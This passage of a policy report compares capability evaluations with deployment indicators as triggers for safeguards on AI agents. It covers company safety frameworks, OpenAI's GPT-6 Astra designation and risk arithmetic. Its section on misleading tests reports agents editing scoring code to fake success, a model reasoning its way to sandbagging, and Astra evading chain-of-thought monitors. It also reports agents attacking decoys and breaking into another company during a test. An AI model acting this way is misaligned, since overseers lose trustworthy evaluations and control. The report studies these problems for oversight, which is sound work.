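# Deployment Indicators and Capability Evaluations as Triggers for Responses to AI Agent Risk

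## What a trigger is, and the two kinds compared

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Because agents act, their errors or misuse can do damage directly. Companies and governments therefore want to decide in advance when an agent needs stronger safeguards. One way to do this is to set a trigger, a rule that specifies a response for when a measured quantity reaches a threshold. Capability triggers use capability evaluations, which test what a model or agent can do under controlled conditions. Deployment triggers use deployment indicators, which measure how people use agents in practice, such as the number of users, the actions agents take, the permissions they have or how long they run without a human.

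A user might connect an agent to an email inbox and a bank account so that it can read invoices, judge which are genuine and pay them. Before release, a tester can build a mock inbox and a mock bank and run the agent through, say, 1,000 invoices, including some forgeries and some with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The tester can also ask for something no honest customer would want, such as opening several accounts and moving money between them to get past the mock bank's fraud checks. If the agent can do this, the tester finds out before any customer signs up.

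Suppose the agent goes on sale, a million people each let it make one payment a day, and it sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. That makes 100 misdirected payments a day, which a regulator with access to complaints and payment records would soon notice. The tester would probably have missed the fault, because at that rate a run of 1,000 invoices has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. Even a run without errors rules out only error rates above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 mistakes a day at this scale. The regulator also learns things no test could have shown, such as whether most users switched off the confirmation step in their first week, or what share of the bad payments the banks reversed. But the regulator learns about the laundering ability only after someone has used it and the money has moved.

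### The five parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. American regulators, for example, more closely supervise banks with $250 billion or more in assets. For agents, it helps to split the rule into five parts, because a trigger can fail at any of them.

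The first part of a trigger is the quantity it measures. For the payment agent, this might be the share of test runs in which the agent gets money past the mock fraud checks, or the number of payments per week that no human approved. A deployment indicator does not have to count users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which deals with systems that companies run in-house, suggests attaching obligations to any system that reaches sensitive infrastructure or operates with reduced safeguards. It also considers a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computation used to run a model. Such a limit would be harder for companies to game, but it may not track risk directly.

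Someone then has to do the measuring, whether the developer, an outside laboratory, a government body, or in our case perhaps the banks. Drawing on New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, the California working group warns that a policy may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

A threshold is always a little arbitrary because most risks vary continuously. An agent that makes 5.1 million unapproved payments a week is hardly more dangerous than one that makes 4.9 million. But a threshold makes it clear which side an agent falls on.

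The response should be a specific safeguard, such as restricted access, monitoring, human approval or a pause. A vague response leaves the hard decision about what to do until after the trigger is met. Some AI companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for handling dangerous capabilities, have this weakness. In its framework, Amazon promises "Safety Measures and Security Measures" once a model reaches a critical capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only partial credit on deployment measures, partly because a model that can mount cyberattacks probably needs different safeguards from one that can automate AI research.

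Finally, a trigger needs a rule for when to lift the safeguard, which is easy to forget. If the safeguard switches off at the same value that switched it on, ordinary weekly fluctuations will turn it on and off repeatedly, so a sensible rule sets a lower exit value and requires the figure to stay at or below it for a while. If misdirected payments fall after a regulator requires human approval, the approval may be the reason, so the fall alone is a poor argument for removing the requirement.

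In a complete capability trigger for the payment agent, an outside laboratory could measure how often the agent gets money past simulated fraud checks. If the agent succeeds in more than 20% of runs (all numbers here are invented), the developer must verify the identity of every user and require human approval for each new payee. The developer must keep those safeguards until the laboratory has shown that a replacement stops the same attack. In a deployment trigger running alongside it, the provider could report the number of unapproved payments each week from its usage telemetry, the records its systems collect automatically. If the weekly count exceeds five million, every payment to a new payee is held for 24 hours. This rule ends once the count has stayed below three million for six months.

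### Ability, tendency, permission and use

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows how much leading companies' definitions differ. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The definition at the start of this section deliberately requires only that the system act through tools, and leaves its degree of independence to be measured.

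People often conflate four facts about agents when they argue about the risk from them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish the first two, capabilities and propensities. A model is capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its propensities are how it tends to behave. A model may be able to explain how to build a biological weapon and still refuse to do so. The payment agent may be able to spot a forged invoice but tend to pay without checking.

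*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents benchmarks for four tendencies of AI systems, including risk aversion and the habit of making claims about things they don't know. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance.

But a tendency is hard to measure before release. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer is unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model does. An agent has a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and turns its output into commands. It might come across the decisive fact among many emails and chat messages, with nobody pointing it out. A model asked whether it would pay a suspicious invoice has already been told that the invoice is suspicious. They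 call their evidence preliminary and the question open, but their argument is a reason to test the whole agent with its tools attached.

The third fact is what the agent is permitted to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and treats permissions as a way to narrow them. Capability limits what a system can do, and how close it gets to that limit depends partly on what people give it access to. For example, an agent capable of emptying a bank account can spend at most $50 a day if its connection to the account caps payments at that amount.

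The fourth is how much people use it. Exposure, the broader term, is how much people and systems are subject to agents' actions. It takes into account the number of actions, what they can affect and whether anyone can undo them. Reach is only the number of people who interact directly with a given model. A company treasurer whose agent moves $10 million at a time adds one person to reach but a great deal to exposure.

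For frequent small mistakes, the four facts fit together in a rough sum:

expected daily loss = payments per day × chance that a payment goes wrong × average loss per bad payment

The amount of use sets the first term, ability and tendency together drive the second, and permissions cap the third. With a million payments a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 and an average unrecovered loss of $80 per error, the expected loss is $8,000 a day. This calculation is a poor guide to rare disasters. If one criminal with one account can use the agent to rob a payment network, the number of ordinary users hardly matters, so it is more useful to know whether the agent can do it. Much of the dispute between advocates of the two kinds of trigger arises because they have different sorts of harm in mind.

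Context also changes what a test result means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a classification system, for which the same measured skill has a different significance in health care or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The most prominent thresholds in AI policy so far do not measure use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three types of threshold and gives each a different role.

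A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ such operations. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

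A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues make ability the main trigger for additional safety measures because it is more closely tied to risk than compute is, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

A risk threshold states directly what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. Other industries have them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In principle, such limits are the best basis for a decision because they concern the harm itself. But AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the main basis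 for decisions, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Deployment indicators measure a part of risk that compute and capability both leave out. Koessler and colleagues write that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. They add that a capability threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, finds that capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' frameworks but acknowledges that on their own they may miss how people use a system after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues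 that training-compute thresholds overlook a whole class of highly capable deployments, because some of what a system can do depends on how people run it after training.

How widely an agent is used is not a better measure of risk than its capability. An agent that suggests recipes to 50 million people, for example, can do very little harm.

### What experts said about using several metrics

The best evidence on whether specialists want one metric or several is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. They invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network of AI specialists and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Separately,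 45 people took part in a public consultation with six open-ended questions.

Experts agreed that different thresholds should play different roles and use different metrics, with a mean rating of 1.13. They gave the same rating to thresholds based on capabilities together with mitigations, and 1.07 to thresholds based on estimated risk. The statement closest to a deployment trigger scored 0.94. It said that some thresholds should depend on other factors, such as the number and type of users, the deployment context or the release strategy. Training compute scored only 0.28 and divided participants the most. In the consultation, 14 people named deployment context and user reach as a basis for thresholds, while 19 named capabilities.

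The 0.94 is encouraging for deployment triggers, but the statement covered several things, so a participant who cared only about release strategy could have agreed with it while thinking user counts worthless. The survey also concerned advanced AI in general rather than agents. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive. Every question was optional, and because the survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, it may have implied that they are.

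Among the parts of a trigger, participants gave the clearest answer on measurement. Of all 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a system had crossed a threshold, and they wanted checks both before deployment (1.46) and after it (1.04).

Less thought went into when a response should end. Under one survey statement, which scored 0.83, companies without adequate mitigations would pause "until the thresholds are no longer exceeded". This wording works because the survey defined a capability threshold by capabilities and adequate mitigations together, so a company can get back below the threshold by adding mitigations. If the threshold refers to capabilities alone, as it does in this report, a model that has crossed it normally stays above it.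 The company can end the pause once the mitigations are in place, but it has to keep them in place afterward.

### When each can be read, and who holds the data

The California working group points out that different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get evaluation results only once the model is finished and can know the effects of use only after deployment. This timing limits which requirements can be attached to a trigger. For example, a rule about how to handle training data does little good if the developer doesn't learn that it applies until the product has millions of users.

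The two kinds of trigger also differ in who can get the data. Outside testers can repeat an evaluation if the developer gives them access to the model. Whoever runs the model holds the usage data, and the developer may not have it, especially for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The working group suggests collecting it from the companies that host models, which can count downloads, queries or users. Little of this data is public so far. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which graded 14 developers on openness, gave them an average of 15% for information about downstream impact, their lowest-scoring area. Regulators still have an interest in usage data, and the EU's AI Act already lets them consider a model's reach.

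| | Capability trigger | Deployment trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | What a model or agent can do in a test, including things no user has asked for | What agents do in real use: actions taken, permissions held, time run without a human |
| When | Once there is a model to test, which can be before release | Only after people have begun to use the agent |
| Who holds the data | The developer, and outside testers with access to the model | Whoever runs or hosts the model, and businesses such as banks that handle the agent's actions; for open models, possibly nobody has the full picture |

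## How capability evaluations trigger safeguards

Most capability triggers come from AI companies' own safety frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of them set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

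### From threat model to safeguard

A company starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use the system to cause severe harm, or how the system could cause it unprompted. For the payment agent, the threat might be a criminal with no banking knowledge who opens 40 accounts and has the agent move stolen money between them. The company then asks which step such a person can't manage today. If the hard part is getting transfers past the fraud checks, the company should set the threshold at that step.

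The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of test, which a developer can in principle run one after another. The developer first compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, testing can stop. Otherwise the developer tests the model for the bottleneck, the skill that experts believe an attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm. If the model has that skill, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack. It might ask 30 amateurs to launder money through the mock bank with the agent's help and another 30 to try without it, then compare how many succeed. The simulation measures the agent's contribution most directly, but it takes far more time and people than a benchmark.

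Testers learn little from these tests unless they try hard to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They give the agent suitable tools, try different prompts, let it run longer and check whether a low score reflects refusal or inability, as a determined criminal would. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison state an intention to do this.

Even careful testers miss some ability, so the company should act at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. Suppose it considers the payment agent dangerous at a 20% success rate in laundering attempts, and the agent succeeds in 12% of tests. If one in ten of the failures happened only because of a faulty tool, the true rate is about 21%. A company that had set its action level at 10% would already have responded.

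Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes triggering safeguards earlier, when a model gains the smaller abilities it needs before it can do something dangerous. For money laundering, these might include opening an account unaided and tracking many balances. Developers would report each ability to government AI institutes as soon as they found it. This would give more warning, but the most basic precursors also make an agent useful. Any decent bookkeeping agent can track balances, so a strict safeguard triggered by that ability would mostly restrict harmless products.

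The company then has to decide whether the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If a company decides that its model has crossed the threshold, it can tighten security to prevent theft of the model, and it can restrict or monitor how people use it. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on use. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

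### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has two levels. At High, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, the model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the one METR compared, paired each capability threshold with required safeguards.

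| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in METR's comparison | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, since replaced | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber operations | Cybersecurity | Cyber misuse |
| AI research | Autonomous AI research and development | AI self-improvement | Machine-learning research and development |
| Autonomy | No separate category | No separate category, but both routes to Critical in cyber require the model to work largely alone | Misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developers' intentions |

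The three companies agree on cyberattacks and AI research but differ on autonomy. In METR's comparison, none of them lists autonomous replication (an agent's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running) as a separate threat model, though Magic, a smaller company, does. The three companies' frameworks therefore address an agent's independence mainly when it makes some other harm easier.

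In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which METR had counted among the eight with conditions for halting development. TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, includes the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

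The new policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic removed the response for the hardest case, in which a model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't good enough. The company can still choose to slow down, though outsiders can't rely on that as they could on a rule. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, late in 2026, the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

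### GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented case of a company acting on a capability threshold is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

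On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all its agentic uses, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

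OpenAI had to work out much of this response at short notice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, pointed out that the responses to the Critical level were still unspecified. OpenAI had a general duty to have safeguards during development, but it defined many of the detailed security requirements only in the weeks around the August announcement.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. The pause is weak evidence that the capability trigger works, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a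 test.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first cites Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process.

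Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because a tester can check directly whether an exploit works. But the evidence in OpenAI's announcement comes from the company's own assessment, and generalizing from these targets to "many" critical systems still required judgment.

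Crossing the highest threshold did not stop the release. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it in the following days, while only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber functions. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate classifiers and monitoring had to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

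OpenAI has since restricted other models. On 5 November it introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialized model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the model first to a limited number of customers who test defences by attacking them, and that OpenAI claims it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also confirms that the company had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

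### Time horizons and perplexity

A threshold like "many well-protected systems" gives little warning as models approach it. To get earlier warning, a company needs a measure that rises steadily from one model to the next. The best-known such measure for agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

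METR calculates a model's time horizon by estimating how long skilled people need for each task in a set, running the model on the same tasks and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and hardly any 20-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. Those four hours are the time a skilled person needs, and the agent may finish the same task in ten minutes. Even when a model has a long horizon, people may not let it work alone on long tasks. The gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it gets in practice is called the deployment overhang.

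In 2026, METR's time-horizon measure stopped giving reliable estimates for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose a collection has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes three. One more success or failure would change its rate from 60% to 80% or 40%, and the estimated horizon could shift by many hours. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to establish how long each takes a skilled person.

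Cheating caused a second problem. In June, METR obtained three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. No way of scoring these runs is neutral. Counting them as failures understates the ability of a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them leaves fewer tasks and probably removes the hardest ones, where cheating is most likely. A company with a threshold between METR's values would have had to choose a scoring method before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

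OpenAI has proposed a different common measure. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it argued that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor the model.

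Measuring perplexity requires no long tasks and gives an agent no scorer to manipulate. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Perplexity has a more basic limitation for agents, because connecting the payment agent to a bank makes it more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

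### How tests mislead in both directions

Evaluators usually record only whether an agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs of what agents did during tests and compared their findings with reports from METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026).

Some scores were too high because agents had taken shortcuts. In hacking contests where the goal is to find a hidden string, agents found the strings in online blogs. Coding agents looked up future versions of the software they were supposed to repair. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they did. An agent that does this on a cyber test hasn't shown the skill under test, but breaking into the scoring system may itself take hacking skill, and it shows a tendency to go beyond the assignment.

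Other scores were too low. Tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding missing tools frequently raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of METR tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers have also counted refusals as failures, although a user who gets past the refusal may find that the model can do the task.

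Kirgis and colleagues checked one benchmark in detail, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They used a strict measure that credits an agent with a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. On this measure, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to underestimate leading agents' ability by nearly 50%. The logs also contained failures that would probably be catastrophic in real use. The overall score did not show these failures, so it overstated how ready the agents were for customers.

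A score also depends on how much the tester spends. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cyber agents kept improving by a roughly constant amount each time their token budget, the amount of text they could process, grew by the same factor. If each tenfold increase added ten percentage points, an agent that succeeds in 15% of runs with $100 would succeed in 35% with $10,000. A criminal group expecting to steal millions would pay that, so a company should test at the budget a serious attacker would have, or at least estimate the result from tests at several smaller budgets.

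Another of the paper's examples supports doubts about how well tests predict real use. In SWE-bench, a model passes if its software repair satisfies automated checks, but maintainers would have rejected half of the passing repairs. This matters a lot if a company uses the test to predict how well an agent will do an employee's job, but less for a threshold that concerns attackers, because an exploit can be badly written and still work.

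### When a model may know it is being tested

Faulty tools and leaked answers accidentally distort test results. A capable model can also distort them if it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than usual or sandbag, meaning deliberately score lower. In one test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because performing too well would bring a penalty.

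OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes decoy targets that the company placed in the infrastructure around some very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in about 55% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra may respect limits much better, or it may be better at recognizing a decoy. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere, and advises reading such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

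Testers can look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. That is no evidence that it sandbagged in the cyber tests, and high scores on those tests are hard to explain by sandbagging. The concern is that a future model that scores just below a threshold may have sandbagged.

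In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its risk assessment may underestimate models' hidden capabilities and how often models recognize that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models' internals so that they don't have to rely only on what a model writes and does.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Developers respond to these problems by strengthening safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra 25 days before it was confident enough to designate the model's cyber abilities Critical. Had it waited, staff would have spent those weeks training and testing the model under weaker controls. The approach also helps with sandbagging, if the company decides that a low score it can't trust doesn't rule out the threshold.

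OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also warned that the safeguards on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Restricting access to a cyber model can also hurt defenders, because flaws they could have found with it can stay open for longer. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's access tier for defenders leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. By November, OpenAI had given several European cyber agencies access to its cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review that used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects.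 The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them, a figure OpenAI has an interest in publicizing.

The rule also gets harder to apply as models improve. If every strong model might be sandbagging and no test is long enough to find the models' limits, a company can rule out few dangerous capabilities in any of them. The threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from the rest, and the decision depends on whether the safeguards work. A company that holds back may also fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and gives this as a reason for shared standards.

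## Which agent risks grow with use

Some harms from agents grow with every action agents take, while others need only a single user. This difference largely determines whether a company or regulator should monitor capability or use. Agent risks fall into four groups: severe harms that one user or one agent can cause, accidents that happen at a roughly constant rate, failures that hit many agents at once, and slow changes such as growing dependence on agents.

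### Harms that need only one user

A criminal with one account and a sufficiently capable agent could shut down a hospital's computers even if nobody else used the agent, so a user-count threshold would not protect the hospital. Counting OpenAI's customers would also have given no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The number of users does affect how soon someone tries. Suppose one user in a million is both willing and able to carry out a severe attack with an agent's help (an invented figure). The chance of having at least one such user is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with ten million. A trigger set at ten million users would probably fire after the attack. Setting it at 10,000 would give more warning, though the attacker could still be among the first 10,000. It would also catch a huge number of harmless products, which popularity alone would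 not plausibly make catastrophic.

For this group, the trigger has to be a capability evaluation, preferably before release. Usage data can still help a little. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of the tools developers publish for agents, suggests watching whether tools with an obvious criminal use, such as password guessing, become popular. Growing use of these tools would be an early sign that criminals are gaining new abilities.

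### Accidents at a steady rate

The sum used earlier for misdirected payments works for accidents of any kind:

expected harm = number of actions × probability of failure per action × harm per failure

Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day and one in a million fails, which makes 10 failures a day. The developer then halves the failure rate while use grows tenfold, so agents take 100 million actions a day and fail 50 times. A capability evaluation would correctly show that each action is safer, but the public would face five times as many failures.

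How bad 50 failures a day is depends partly on what the agents replaced. If people used to do the same work with two mistakes per million actions, they would have made 200 mistakes a day at this volume. If nobody would have taken most of these actions without agents, nearly all 50 failures are additional. A deployment trigger suits this group well because frequent small failures quickly produce data, but the first response might sensibly be an investigation or a stricter limit on the failure rate.

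Banks estimate loan losses with a similar formula, multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and the share of that amount the bank would lose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, adapts this formula to agents. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches.

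It is better to count actions than tasks, because risk rises when users hand over longer tasks, even if the number of tasks stays the same. If each step of a task has probability *h* of causing harm, a task with *T* steps has probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* of causing harm at least once. With a one-in-1,000 chance per step, a ten-step task causes harm about 1% of the time and a 100-step task about 9.5% of the time.

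Severity depends on how much of the damage someone can undo. If a bank notices three quarters of wrong payments and recovers 80% of the money in those cases, it gets back 60% overall, so a $1,000 mistake costs $400 on average. If an agent publishes a company's customer records, nobody can make them private again.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn that the failure rate and the cost per failure can rise together. Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day. If one in a million fails on an ordinary day, at a cost of $100 each, the day's losses are $1,000. If an attack on one day in a hundred raises the failure rate to 100 per million and the cost to $10,000 each, that day's losses are $10 million. A regulator who extrapolated from ordinary days would expect losses of $100,000 over 100 days, but the actual total would be about $10.1 million.

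### Failures that hit many agents at once

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly each day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies are affected each day, and the others can help them or take over their work. If all the agents fail together, nothing happens for 99 days on average, and then all 1,000 companies are affected at once. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so the formula for expected harm gives the same result.

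Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the mathematics behind this. Suppose *N* agents each act with some error, σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because independent errors cancel out, but the second term doesn't change. If ρ is 0.5, the variance stays above half that of a single agent, however many agents there are.

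To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, and analysts' opinions. The researchers compared the part of each model's trades that the price gap did not explain. For a single model, this part had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. More capable pairs behaved more alike. After controlling for capability, Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company.

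This complicates the use of market share as a deployment indicator. A bank that buys agents from two rival companies may get less protection than it expects if both agents reason in similar ways. But seven models are a small sample, and the 21 pairs overlap, so the test could easily have missed an effect of sharing a provider. There is broader evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison of over 350 models. In that comparison, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

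*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes correlated failures caused by similar reasoning from those caused by dependence on the same few model and cloud providers. Market share directly affects the second kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written from an insurer's perspective, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. A flaw that one of them accidentally introduced could quickly reach every application built on its model. Withdrawing a popular model could also change the risks of many businesses at once.

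A company may not know how much it depends on a single AI provider, because its payroll firm and fraud-detection supplier might rely on the same provider that it uses for its own agents. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms can neither see nor fix such a shared dependency on their own. A regulator would have to collect the data across firms.

### Bank runs and floods of requests

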